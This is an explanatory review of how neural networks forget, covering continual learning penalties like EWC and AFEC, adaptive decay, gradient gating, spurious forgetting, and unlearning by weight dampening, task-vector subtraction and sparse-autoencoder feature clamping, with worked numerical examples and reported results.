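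The researchers tested the layer on standard sets of small images. In a network that had learned to recognise clothing, they could remove almost 80 per cent of the neurons, starting with the least important, and lose less than 10 per cent in accuracy. When they started with the most important, removing fewer than 5 per cent made performance collapse. In a network much larger than the clothing task needed, the layer improved test accuracy by nearly 13 per cent. It also helped an existing preservation method handle ten tasks in sequence.

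These results are good evidence that the layer identifies the neurons a network needs. They provide little evidence about suppressing knowledge, because Peng and colleagues did not try to make the network forget a particular fact or category. The forgetting they describe is mainly a way of using fewer neurons.

### Networks that follow a forgetting curve

Hatua, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning using Forgetting Neural Networks*, did set out to remove the influence of particular data. They took their mechanism from the forgetting curve of Hermann Ebbinghaus, the German psychologist who pioneered experiments on memory. People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, a pattern that the researchers represent as

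φ(t) = e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time since learning and τ sets how slowly the memory fades. When t equals τ, φ is about 0.37. A forgetting layer multiplies its weights by φ. In a simple network, this scales both the signals entering the layer's neurons and those leaving them, so every output is multiplied by φ².

Shrinking every output by the same factor does not change which is largest. When t equals τ, φ² is about 0.14, so in the earlier example the logits of the old and new answers fall from 3 and 2 to 0.41 and 0.27. The old answer drops from 73 to 53 per cent probability but is still the more likely one. The decay also weakens what the network learned from the retain set as much as what it learned from the forget set.

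Hatua and colleagues also tried giving each neuron its own decay rate, set at random, by the neuron's position in the layer, or by how active the neuron was. Unequal rates can change which answer scores highest, but none of these schemes picks out the neurons that matter most for the forget set.

The researchers divided a set of 60,000 handwritten digits into 50,000 images to retain and 10,000 to forget, and divided a set of clothing pictures in much the same way. They alternated ordinary training with training under decay. In the fixed-rate version, they went through the data twice without decay and four times with it, and repeated this cycle five times. Accuracy fell in each decay phase and recovered in the next learning phase. The low points gradually rose, somewhat as human forgetting slows after repeated study.

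To check whether the network had forgotten, the researchers used a membership inference attack, an attempt to infer from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. A score of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing. They looked for moments when the network reached 95 per cent accuracy and the attack scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Networks with two forgetting layers reached this target on the clothing pictures. A comparison method that fine-tuned a trained network did not reach it on either set of images.

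This is weak evidence of selective forgetting. The published algorithm uses the "training data" in both phases and the forget set only to calculate the attack's score. Hatua and colleagues report that the score came close to 0.5 for an arbitrary forget set, and that the repeated phases reduced overfitting. A network that hardly overfits behaves similarly on training examples and new ones, so the attack could fail even if the network had learned from every image in the forget set. A comparison with a retraining baseline would have been more informative than one with fine-tuning.

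### How much of the analogy holds?

*Temporarily Unavailable* (Tempel, Niederée and colleagues, 2019), a paper by psychologists and computer scientists, identifies four features of inhibition in human memory. Inhibition makes thinking more efficient by reducing interference from irrelevant information. It depends on activation, since a memory that does not compete needs no inhibition. It is also linked to context, such as the task a person is doing, and it is temporary. The artificial systems share only some of these features.

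| System | Reduces interference | Depends on activity | Depends on context | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped rule | Yes | Yes | Not directly | No, the weights stay changed |
| Controller that switches neurons | Yes, between tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forgetting layer with gates | Partly | Yes | No | Only the gates vary |
| Forgetting curve | No clear evidence | In one version | No | Only through more training |

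The U-shaped rule best matches the way memory inhibition depends on activity, because a competitor that stays inactive isn't weakened. The gates of Peng and colleagues also respond to activity, but to the activity of single neurons, each of which may contribute to many memories. With a fixed decay rate, the networks of Hatua and colleagues respond only to the passage of time. They resemble human memory in the shape of a curve, which psychologists can explain without inhibition.

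Only Ierusalem's controller selects what to suppress according to the task. Tempel and colleagues describe ordinary software that does this more fully. The Semantic Desktop, a program for organising a person's files and messages, gives each item a score that falls when the user neglects it and rises when the user opens something related. Items with low scores are hidden until the user asks to see what the program has "forgotten". In the version that responds to context, the scores of items from one task fall rapidly when the user starts another task and recover when the user returns. This reproduces all four features without changing a neural network.

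The brain may also keep memories intact under inhibition. In *Neural inhibition for continual learning and memory*, Barron (2021) describes an experiment in which people learned to associate pairs of abstract images. Scans of the cortex showed the associations immediately afterwards but not later, although people still remembered the pairs. When electrical stimulation reduced GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical, the associations reappeared in the scans.

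Tempel and colleagues see an advantage in being able to recover inhibited information, because the information may become useful again. This is a drawback for Hatua and colleagues' purpose, because a company that has agreed to erase someone's personal data needs the data to stay forgotten, even if the network later receives more training or a developer reopens its gates.

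## When does forgetting serve a network better than preserving everything?

The networks in the previous section needed special rules or layers to forget. An ordinary network forgets without them when it trains on new material, and it often loses knowledge that its developers wanted to keep. Researchers who study continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another, have therefore concentrated on preventing forgetting. But a network whose weights must stay close to their old values to preserve knowledge may learn new tasks badly.

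### Why new training damages old knowledge

*Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) describes two immediate causes of catastrophic forgetting. First, gradients conflict when changing a weight to lower the loss on the new task raises the loss on the old one. Second, the final layer, which turns the network's internal signals into answers, drifts towards favouring the new task's answers. Over many tasks, a network can also lose plasticity, the ability to form new internal representations, so that it learns slowly as well as forgets. Continual Backpropagation, one of five strategies compared in *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* (2026), tries to maintain plasticity by adding randomness to dormant weights.

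Average accuracy can hide losses on individual questions. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained a small Qwen3 language model on medical exam questions and tested it on four other tasks. Its average accuracy on those tasks rose by 0.05 percentage points, but its answers changed from right to wrong on 3.56 per cent of the questions and from wrong to right on 3.61 per cent.

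### Replaying old examples

The most direct way to preserve old knowledge is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data so that the gradient reflects both. Developers who no longer have the old data can use the model to generate substitutes before the new training begins.

Cho and colleagues tested replay while teaching a model to classify the stance of Chinese texts. They replayed either real examples from four tasks the model could already do or questions and answers that a saved copy of the model wrote for those tasks. They then measured accuracy on four other tasks that were not replayed. Without replay, accuracy on these fell by an average of 4.3 points, and replaying a single old task hardly helped. Replaying all four old tasks raised accuracy by 0.9 points with real examples and 1.1 points with generated ones. The model improved by about 28 points on stance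 classification in every case.

Replay is less attractive when the amount of training is fixed. When Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical examples with generated replay, the largest drop on any other task shrank from 1.56 to 0.68 points, but the gain in medicine also shrank, from 1.17 to 0.49.

Some forgetting, however, comes from poor training settings and brings no benefit. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. At the lowest rate, a model gained 12 points on the new task and kept 97 per cent of its previously correct answers on other tasks. At a rate 30 times higher, it gained 10 points and kept 82 per cent. Both comparisons rest on only two runs per setting.

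### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples during new training. After the network has learned the old task, EWC records the value of every weight and an estimate of how much the old task depends on it. It then adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

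Here θ stands for all the network's current weights, L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task, and Σ sums the terms for every weight. For weight i, θᵢ is its current value, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the old task, and Fᵢ is its Fisher importance. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Because the distance is squared, moving a weight twice as far from its old value quadruples its penalty.

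A weight's Fisher importance is its average squared gradient over old examples run through the trained network. Each gradient measures how sharply the log of an answer's probability would change if the weight changed slightly. Without squaring, the gradients would roughly cancel, because training on the old task stops near a point where they average to zero. Suppose two examples give one weight gradients of 2 and −2, and another weight gradients of 0.1 and −0.1. Both averages are zero, but the Fisher importances are 4 and 0.01, so EWC penalizes changes to the first weight 400 times as heavily.

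### What preservation costs

Consider a network with a single weight, w. The old task works best when w is 1 and the new task when w is −1, with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². If the Fisher importance is 1, EWC minimises

½(w + 1)² + (λ/2)(w − 1)²

The minimum is where the slope is zero, at w = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1).

| Penalty strength λ | Final weight | Loss on old task | Loss on new task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
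| 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/3 | −0.5 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 1.64 |

A stronger penalty reduces the loss on the old task but increases it on the new one. *RECALL* (2026), a study of models that control robots, also notes that a larger penalty strength λ better preserves earlier behaviour but may limit what the robot learns from new demonstrations.

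No choice of λ brings the total below 1. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, derives this minimum for any two tasks that disagree about a shared weight. If a and b measure how steeply the two losses rise and δ is the distance between the preferred values, the smallest possible total is

½ × ab/(a + b) × δ²

With a = b = 1 and δ = 2, this gives 1. In a simulation of two conflicting tasks, Störk found that ordinary training raised the loss on the old task by 13.94. Full protection prevented that increase but left the loss on the new task at 13.94.

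The conflict disappears if the new task can use weights that the old one does not need. It also disappears if the input identifies the task, because the network can then learn a different response for each.

### Active forgetting

In *AFEC*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed relaxing the penalty where old knowledge interferes with new learning. They took the idea from fruit flies, whose nerve cells form extra connections during learning and later prune them back to the original number.

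Their method begins by training a temporary second set of weights on the new task alone, with no penalty for departing from the old solution. It records where each of these weights ends up, eᵢ, and its Fisher importance for the new task, Eᵢ. The main network then trains with two penalties:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)² + (λₑ/2) × Σ Eᵢ (θᵢ − eᵢ)²

The first penalty pulls each weight towards its old value, and the second pulls it towards the value that suits the new task. A weight that matters only to the old task stays near its old value, while one that matters more to the new task can move. The strength of the second penalty, λₑ, is proportional to β/(1 − β), where β is a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1. At β = 0 this penalty vanishes and the method is ordinary EWC. As β approaches 1, the old task loses its influence. Afterwards the program discards the temporary weights,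 so the network does not grow.

In the one-weight example, the temporary weight would settle at −1. If λ is 3 and λₑ is 2, the main weight moves from 0.5 to 0, exactly as it would if we had cut λ from 3 to 1, so the second penalty does nothing there that weakening the first could not. A real network's loss has a more complicated shape, and the temporary weights may find a solution that the main network would not reach while penalized for moving away from its old one. Wang and colleagues also searched for the best settings of each method they compared, so a badly chosen λ is unlikely to explain their gains over EWC.

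The networks learned groups of image categories in sequence, and the researchers then measured average accuracy across all the groups.

| Image tasks | Plain training | EWC | AFEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 groups of related objects | 28.4% | 51.7% | 55.2% |
| 20 random groups of objects | 33.5% | 69.2% | 72.3% |
| 10 groups of bird species | 39.8% | 42.3% | 43.1% |
| 10 groups of varied photographs | 44.8% | 73.8% | 75.5% |

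The benefit was larger on Atari video games, where the best strategies differ greatly from game to game. Networks that had already learned other games scored 31 to 54 per cent lower on a new game than networks that started from scratch. Adding the forgetting term to EWC raised the best scores on new games by an average of 28 to 51 per cent, depending on the order of the games.

In the object-recognition tests, AFEC did better than EWC because it learned the new tasks better, while forgetting earlier tasks about as much. These experiments therefore show that protecting old knowledge too strictly hinders learning, but they provide little evidence that losing old knowledge is useful in itself. The networks were also small and learned mostly from scratch. *Incorporating Neuro-Inspired Adaptability for Continual Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) again found active forgetting useful,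 in a design with several learners modelled on part of the fly's brain.

### When the old answers stop being right

The case for forgetting is stronger when the world changes. In *Learning to Forget*, Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026) studied networks that see each example once and must keep up with changing targets. They applied weight decay, which multiplies a weight by 1 − d at every step before adding the usual update. A weight with decay rate d retains information from roughly the last 1/d steps, or about 50 steps when d is 0.02.

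The FADE method gives each weight its own decay rate and adjusts it according to the network's prediction errors. In a test with 20 inputs, of which only five mattered, the rates settled near 0.02 for the useful inputs and 0.9 for the useless ones. In a harder test, FADE raised the decay rate for outputs whose targets changed often and lowered it for outputs with fixed targets. Its error was about half that of AdamW, a standard training method with a single decay rate.

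The researchers also trained networks to recognise handwritten characters while reshuffling all the labels every 2,500 images. FADE averaged 81 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 per cent for the best earlier method and 26 per cent for plain training. But a fixed decay rate reached 80 per cent when the researchers tuned it carefully and applied it only to the final layer. The earlier layers' ability to recognise shapes remained useful after each reshuffle, and only the link from shapes to labels went out of date. Most of the benefit therefore came from limiting forgetting to the final layer. FADE's main advantage was that it worked well even from a poor initial decay rate.

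Forgetting can also remove mistakes. Störk trained a model on data with some random label errors, then on a second task. The model's loss on the original training examples rose by 1.99, which would count as forgetting on a standard test, but its loss on new examples of the first task fell by 3.37. The second task had partly erased the errors the model had memorised. A preservation method that relied on the original training examples would have preserved those errors too.

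Replacing a mistaken belief is not always forgetting, however. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, define forgetting as a loss of information from a learner's earlier predictions when new evidence does not justify that loss. They prove that an ideal learner, which updates its beliefs exactly according to the rules of probability, can adapt without forgetting. Real networks only approximate this ideal, and in the paper's experiments, a moderate amount of forgetting could make learning more efficient.

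### Protecting only what an update would harm

Störk's analysis suggests protecting the shared parts of a network selectively. A gate can let new training change them when the tasks agree and block the change when they conflict.

The first version of this gate measures how much the tasks overlap in the internal signals they use. Störk tested it on handwritten digits at five rotations, which have much in common. Plain training averaged 71 per cent accuracy. Full protection, which blocks any change along directions that earlier tasks use, reached only 68 per cent because it also prevented helpful sharing. The gate reached 77 per cent and replay 80 per cent. On pairs of digits with little overlap, the gate blocked all such changes and matched full protection exactly.

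This version failed on language. News reports and film reviews share so much basic grammar and vocabulary that the gate classified them as similar tasks and switched off its protection. Störk therefore built another gate that checks the effect of each update directly. It keeps a sample of a few thousand words or word pieces from each past kind of text and calculates whether the next training step would raise the loss on any of these samples. If so, it replaces the step with the nearest one that would not.

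Suppose new training would raise one weight by 0.2 and another by 0.3. Raising the first would increase the loss on film reviews, and changing the second would not affect it. The gate cancels the first change and keeps the second. If new training would instead lower the first weight by 0.2, the gate would allow both changes, since lowering the first weight would reduce the loss on film reviews. Full protection would block the change to the first weight in either case.

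Störk trained pythia-410m, a language model with about 410 million weights, on news, film reviews, encyclopaedia articles and tweets in turn, and measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on earlier domains.

| Method | Final average loss | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 3.625 | 0.324 |
| Full protection | 3.617 | 0.319 |
| Gate that checks one past domain per step | 3.605 | 0.300 |
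| Gate that checks every past domain | 3.536 | 0.206 |

The last gate reduced forgetting by 36 per cent compared with plain training and gave the lowest overall loss. In terms of probability, plain training cut the typical chance the model gave to the correct next piece of earlier text by 28 per cent, compared with 19 per cent with the gate. A second set of runs gave almost the same result.

This is good evidence for selective protection, though it comes from three runs of a small model in each set. On a series of image tasks that all conflicted with one another, the gate improved accuracy only about half as much as a method that protected whole groups of directions. At a lower learning rate, the language model hardly forgot anything, and all the methods tied.

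Störk calculates that better training could have prevented at least 97 per cent of the forgetting in the language experiment. The calculation is based on a classifier that could tell the four kinds of text apart almost perfectly, so a single model could in principle learn to treat each differently.

*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) applies a gate to whole edits instead of single training steps. Each edit is a small set of added weights that teaches the model new facts. Before merging an edit, the program measures how much it would harm what the model learned from earlier edits, for instance by counting correct answers. If the harm exceeds a set limit, the program looks for the largest fraction of the edit that stays within the limit, and rejects the edit if even a small fraction exceeds it. Of three measures of harm, counting correct answers gave the best results over sequences of eight edits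 to a 7-billion-parameter model. The main results compare these measures with one another, so they provide little evidence of how much the gate improves on ordinary editing. The gate could also obstruct corrections, because if the test questions included a fact that had since changed, the program would count the new answer as damage.

### Knowledge that only seems lost

In all these comparisons, the evidence for forgetting is worse performance, but a network can perform worse while the knowledge is still stored. Zheng and colleagues named this "spurious forgetting" in 2025, after finding that brief training on a few old examples could restore abilities that a model seemed to have lost.

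In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new biographies whose answers resembled those in B. The model's recall of set A collapsed, then partly recovered as training continued, even though set A never reappeared in the training data. Recall later declined slowly.

The researchers explain the collapse with a simpler model of memory. Facts share some of their internal representation, so learning many new facts with similar answers shifts the signals for all the old facts in the same direction. Suppose the correct answer to an old question has a logit of 3, a wrong answer from set A has 1, and an answer from set B has 0. If the shift adds 4 to every answer from set B, the model picks an answer from that set. The correct answer still beats the wrong answer from set A by 2, and subtracting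 the shift would make it the model's top choice again.

The recovery depends on normalisation, which keeps the overall size of a network's internal signals constant, so as the shared shift grows, the part of the signal that distinguishes one fact from another has to shrink. This eventually makes the new facts hard to tell apart too, and further training then reverses the shift. Meanwhile, smaller changes that affect each old fact differently accumulate and cause the slow, lasting decline. When the new answers resembled both A and B, the model forgot both sets gradually, without a collapse.

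Palit and colleagues tested this explanation by subtracting the shared shift, which eliminated the collapse in the transformer. In a language model already trained on ordinary text, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts without reducing accuracy on new ones.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found traces of facts that a model could no longer use. They taught a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 twenty invented facts, one at a time. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, the model ended up correctly answering 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46 per cent.

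In a further experiment, using varied training examples for later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 points, while using them for the earlier fact itself had no clear effect. Making successive updates overlap less did not clearly help either, but the updates had barely overlapped to begin with.

In 54 cases, the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. Learning the fact had raised the log-probability of a sentence stating it, and a median of 69 per cent of that increase still remained. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a model can stop using a fact without erasing it. Spurious forgetting is in effect accidental suppression, and a developer trying to delete a fact could mistake it for deletion.

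### Choosing between preserving, relaxing and suppressing

The evidence favours preservation when old knowledge is still correct and the input shows which knowledge applies, as with Störk's four kinds of text. Replay is a strong choice if developers can store or generate suitable examples. If they can keep only small samples, a gate can reduce the harm. Before using either, they should check whether a lower learning rate or more varied training data would prevent most of the forgetting.

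Relaxing protection makes more sense when an old solution is a poor starting point for a new task, as in the Atari games, or when the targets keep changing. Even then, developers should relax it selectively, because most of what the network had learned about shapes was still useful after the labels were reshuffled.

When a fact becomes outdated, such as the name of the prime minister, there is no useful compromise between the old answer and the new one. In the one-weight example there was, because a weight of 0 lay halfway between the best weights for the two tasks. A network should give the new name when someone asks who holds office today, but it should still give the old name when someone asks who held office in an earlier year, so erasing the old name would be a mistake. Suppression suits this case because it can reduce the old name's influence on the first question and leave it available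 for the second.

Removing dangerous or private knowledge requires a targeted method, such as dampening the weights most important to that knowledge. Ordinary forgetting depends on what the network learns next and may leave the knowledge intact.

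## How can stored knowledge be turned down inside a trained network?

Developers can weaken some of the knowledge stored in a trained network with little or no further training. They can shrink the individual weights that matter most to the forget set (the data to be forgotten), or shift the weights as a whole away from an unwanted skill. They can also leave the weights unchanged and reduce certain activations each time the network runs.

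### Shrinking selected weights

Elastic weight consolidation uses Fisher importance to choose which weights to protect. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, used the same score to choose which weights to weaken. Large networks memorise some of their training examples, and the researchers reasoned that certain weights specialise in those examples. In their example, weakening such weights might stop a network from recognising Jane Smith without harming its ability to recognise that a picture shows a person.

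Their method, selective synaptic dampening, calculates two importances for every weight: Fᵢ(forget) over the forget set and Fᵢ(all) over all the training data. It selects weight i if

Fᵢ(forget) > α × Fᵢ(all)

and multiplies it by

βᵢ = min(λ × Fᵢ(all) / Fᵢ(forget), 1)

All other weights stay as they are. The threshold α sets how specialised a weight must be before the method changes it, and a smaller λ shrinks the selected weights further. The cap at 1 prevents a large λ from enlarging a weight.

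Suppose α is 10 and λ is 1, the settings that Foster and colleagues used most often. If a weight of 0.8 has an importance of 0.5 on the forget set and 0.02 on all the data, the ratio is 25. This exceeds the threshold of 10, so the method multiplies the weight by 1/25, reducing it to 0.032. A second weight of 0.8, with importances of 0.08 and 0.02, has a ratio of 4 and stays at 0.8.

Comparing the forget set with all the data, instead of with the retain set, saves work because developers can calculate the overall importances once, store them and discard the training data. Each new request then needs only a pass over its own forget set. But this comparison also limits how much the method can forget. Fisher importance is an average, so if the forget set makes up a fraction p of the data, a weight's overall importance is at least p times its importance to the forget set. The ratio of forget-set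 importance to overall importance therefore cannot exceed 1/p. With a threshold of 10, the formula selects no weights if the forget set is a tenth of the data or more. Foster and colleagues leave forgetting large portions of the data to future work.

The researchers considered pruning, which sets the selected weights to zero. Pruning every weight with any importance to the forget set would ruin the network, because nearly all weights have some. Adding the threshold helps, but pruning still treats a weight that barely exceeds it the same as one that exceeds it a hundredfold. To protect the retain set, developers would have to raise the threshold so far that many specialised weights were left unpruned. Dampening lets borderline weights keep more of their value, though the difference is modest at the usual settings. A weight just over the threshold loses 90 per cent of its value, and one with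 a ratio of 100 loses 99 per cent.

### How well dampening works

In one test, the researchers made a network with 11 million weights forget rockets, one of the 100 image categories it had learned. The last column below gives the share of rocket images that a membership inference attack identified as training examples.

| Network | Accuracy on other categories | Accuracy on rockets | Rockets identified as training data |
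|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3% | 80.9% | 93.4% |
| Retrained without rockets | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Dampened | 74.5% | 0% | 2.2% |

The dampened network closely resembles the retraining baseline on the measures used. Dampening changed only 1.7 per cent of the weights and took about two minutes, compared with half an hour for retraining.

A dampened network matches a retrained one less closely when the forget set resembles the remaining data. In another test, networks learned 20 broad categories, and the researchers removed pictures of the sea from the category of natural scenes. A retrained network still put 91 per cent of sea pictures in the right category, because it had seen other landscapes. The dampened network classified only 75 per cent correctly, so it had forgotten too much. A larger network, a vision transformer, forgot too little. The attack still identified 82 per cent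 of its sea pictures as training data, compared with 66 per cent after retraining.

Fisher importance requires the correct label for every example. A developer who wants a network to forget a catalogue of copyrighted images may not have labels, so Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, replaced the score with one based only on the network's outputs:

Ωᵢ = average of | ∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ |

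Here f(x) is the list of outputs for input x, and ‖f(x)‖² is the sum of their squares. The score measures how much this sum would change if weight θᵢ moved slightly. The rest of the method is unchanged.

The loss-free version did about as well as the original method on most categories and better on some. After unlearning lamps, the vision transformer still recognised 37 per cent of them with the original method and none with the loss-free version. When the forget set was babies, the original method cut the smaller network's accuracy on the other categories to 44 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for a retrained network.

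The threshold matters for both versions. With the loss-free score, rockets gave these results:

| Threshold α | Accuracy on other categories | Accuracy on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0% |
| 5 | 75% | 0% |
| 10 | 76% | 0% |
| 25 | 76% | 0% |
| 50 | 76% | 72% |

The method works at settings from 5 to 25, but a setting of 1 wrecks the network and a setting of 50 barely reduces its accuracy on rockets. A developer therefore has to check accuracy on both the forgotten and the retained data after each edit. Foster and colleagues also warn that damage to the retain set will eventually build up over repeated forgetting requests, because the method has no repair step.

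### Results that depend on the training run

Dampening in principle has no random element, so running it twice on the same network should give the same result. Foster and colleagues therefore reported no variation for most of their tests. But a developer's network will come from a different training run, with different starting weights. In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained the same small network 75 times from different random starting points and applied several unlearning methods to each copy.

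They also found an error in the original code, which averaged the gradients in each batch of examples before squaring them. For the weight in the earlier example, with gradients of 2 and −2, the code would return an importance of 0 instead of 4. The table shows how much accuracy typically varied between runs, in percentage points, calculated here as the square root of the average variance.

| Method | Spread on the forgotten category | Spread on other categories |
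|---|---|---|
| Dampening, original code | 0.4 | 12.7 |
| Dampening, corrected code | 21.3 | 9.6 |
| Loss-free dampening, original code | 0 | 3.3 |
| Loss-free dampening, corrected code | 0 | 0.2 |

With the corrected code, ordinary dampening removed a category in some runs and left much of it in others. Gradients from pictures in a single category tend to push a weight in the same direction, whereas gradients from mixed data partly cancel. The original code therefore probably understated the overall importances and selected more weights than the formula would. Lanyon and colleagues kept the old threshold of 10 and note that the corrected version needs retuning, which might make it more consistent.

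Measuring the corrected method's accuracy on a forgotten category to within half a percentage point would take an estimated 7,000 or so separately trained networks, while the loss-free version would need only one. The loss-free version was less consistent at removing part of a broad category, and its accuracy on the forgotten pictures varied by about 7 percentage points. Still, it has stronger evidence behind it than the corrected method.

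Neither version is guaranteed to work on a single record. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on every combination of several colours and shapes. They then tried 20 methods and settings for removing one combination at a time, such as the red circle, while keeping others, such as the red triangle and the blue circle. Retraining succeeded for every combination, but ordinary dampening succeeded for none and left the model's output almost unchanged. This is probably because every colour and shape also appears in other combinations, so few weights specialise in a single combination.

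### Subtracting a direction from the weights

Choosing weights one by one is unnecessary if developers can find a direction that represents the unwanted skill. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2022. They train a copy of the model further on the unwanted material, so that it becomes better at what they want to remove, and record how far each weight moves. The list of movements is called a task vector:

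τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

They then move the original model the opposite way:

θ(edited) = θ(original) − λτ

The number λ, usually between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the edit. Suppose a model has weights of 2 and 1, and further training on abusive text changes them to 2.5 and 1.4. The task vector is (0.5, 0.4), and subtracting all of it (λ = 1) from the original weights leaves 1.5 and 0.6. In one experiment by Ilharco and colleagues, subtracting such a vector reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, and the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

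Part of this damage occurs because the task vector includes every change from the extra training. If the first weight in the example moved because the text was abusive and the second because its sentences were short, subtraction makes the model less abusive but also makes its sentences longer. Training on text that differs from ordinary text only in the unwanted trait would reduce the problem, but such text is hard to find for a subject like hazardous biology, which shares most of its vocabulary with medicine.

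A larger λ does not make the edit more selective. Near the bottom of a smooth loss curve, the loss rises with the square of the distance moved, so if the original model has already learned both the forget set and the retain set well, doubling λ roughly quadruples the increase in loss on each. The ratio between the two increases depends on the direction of the vector, which λ does not change.

The direction also depends on how developers do the extra training. A later method, NegMerge, fine-tunes several copies of the network with different settings and subtracts only the weight changes that have the same sign in every copy. It also failed on every combination in Luo and colleagues' test of colours and shapes. The test was severe, since Ilharco and colleagues designed task vectors for broad skills and styles, but the result suggests that subtraction is a poor way to remove one record from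 among similar ones.

### Finding features inside the activations

Dampening and subtraction both change the network for every input. Suppressing activations can be more selective if developers know which activations represent the unwanted topic. This is often hard to tell from individual neurons, because each may respond to several topics and a topic may be spread across many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to sort these mixed signals into recognisable features. It takes the list of activations h from one layer, converts it into a much longer list z, and then reconstructs the original:

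z = f(Ah + b)

ĥ = Dz

A, b and D are weights that the autoencoder learns, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in z so that only a few entries are active at once. Each entry is a feature that ideally responds to one recognisable subject, such as viruses. The matching column of D, written d, is the direction in which that feature pushes the network's activations.

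Clamping fixes a feature at a chosen value c, whatever the input, by adding (c − z) × d to the layer's activations. In the earlier example, the old and new answers had logits of 3 and 2. If a feature with an activity of 6 supplies all of the old answer's logit, at half a point per unit, clamping it to 0 has the same effect as closing the gate. Clamping it to −2 lowers the old answer's logit to −1 and its probability to about 5 per cent. In a real network the effect is less predictable, because later layers transform the signal.

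Developers usually choose features that are active on the forget set and barely active on the retain set. Early attempts clamped these features to a negative value whenever they were active at all. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, found that features are seldom exactly zero, so this rule intervened far too often. They raised the level of activity that triggers the clamp.

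They tested this on Gemma 2, a Google language model with about 2 billion weights. The forget test was the biology part of WMDP, multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. The retain test covered history, geography, ageing and computer science. Guessing would score 25 per cent on either test. They compared the method with RMU, which trains a model to produce random internal signals on hazardous text.

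| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Topic features clamped | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| "Refusal" feature clamped | 27.2% | 53.5% |

The last version used hazardous features only as a trigger: when one became active enough, the program forced a different feature, labelled as relating to refusals, to a large negative value. This version scored closest to chance on hazardous biology but lost about 12 per cent of the model's above-chance performance on other subjects. When the researchers attacked this version and the RMU model with specially chosen strings of text, both produced gibberish. The low biology scores may therefore come more from general disruption once the trigger fires than from the suppression of particular facts.

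### Acting only when the topic comes up

*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) adds a check on the whole input. The method measures how strongly a text activates the chosen features and clamps them only if the result exceeds a threshold. Developers set the threshold using the retain set. At the 95th percentile, about one retained text in 20 will trigger the clamp by mistake. A higher percentile does less damage but lets more of the unwanted topic through.

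On hazardous biology, clamping the features for every input reduced the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, whereas the version with the check kept more than 99 per cent of its original score. Two further tests used forget and retain sets that are much alike. One used two sets of BBC news articles, and the other used the Harry Potter novels and a fan encyclopaedia about them. The scores below measure how well each model answered questions about this material.

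| Version of the model | News to forget | News to retain | Novels to forget | Encyclopaedia to retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 29.5 | 26.8 | 33.9 | 35.3 |
| RMU | 26.6 | 26.4 | 32.6 | 37.1 |
| Clamping with a topic check | 0.4 | 25.7 | 1.8 | 37.1 |

This is strong evidence that clamping can stop a model from answering questions without much harm to related knowledge. Clamping was less effective against copying, lowering the model's score for reproducing the exact text by about 44 per cent on both sets.

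In another experiment, Muhamed and colleagues used no forget set. They searched Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of feature descriptions, for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity" and clamped the 20 most relevant features. This still did better than RMU on the hazardous-knowledge tests, although the researchers had to try several thresholds to find a good one. The method offers a way to suppress general ideas, for which nobody can draw up a complete forget set.

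### Why one person is harder to suppress than a subject

A request to remove personal data covers much less knowledge than a request to remove biology. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) studied such requests with TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them.

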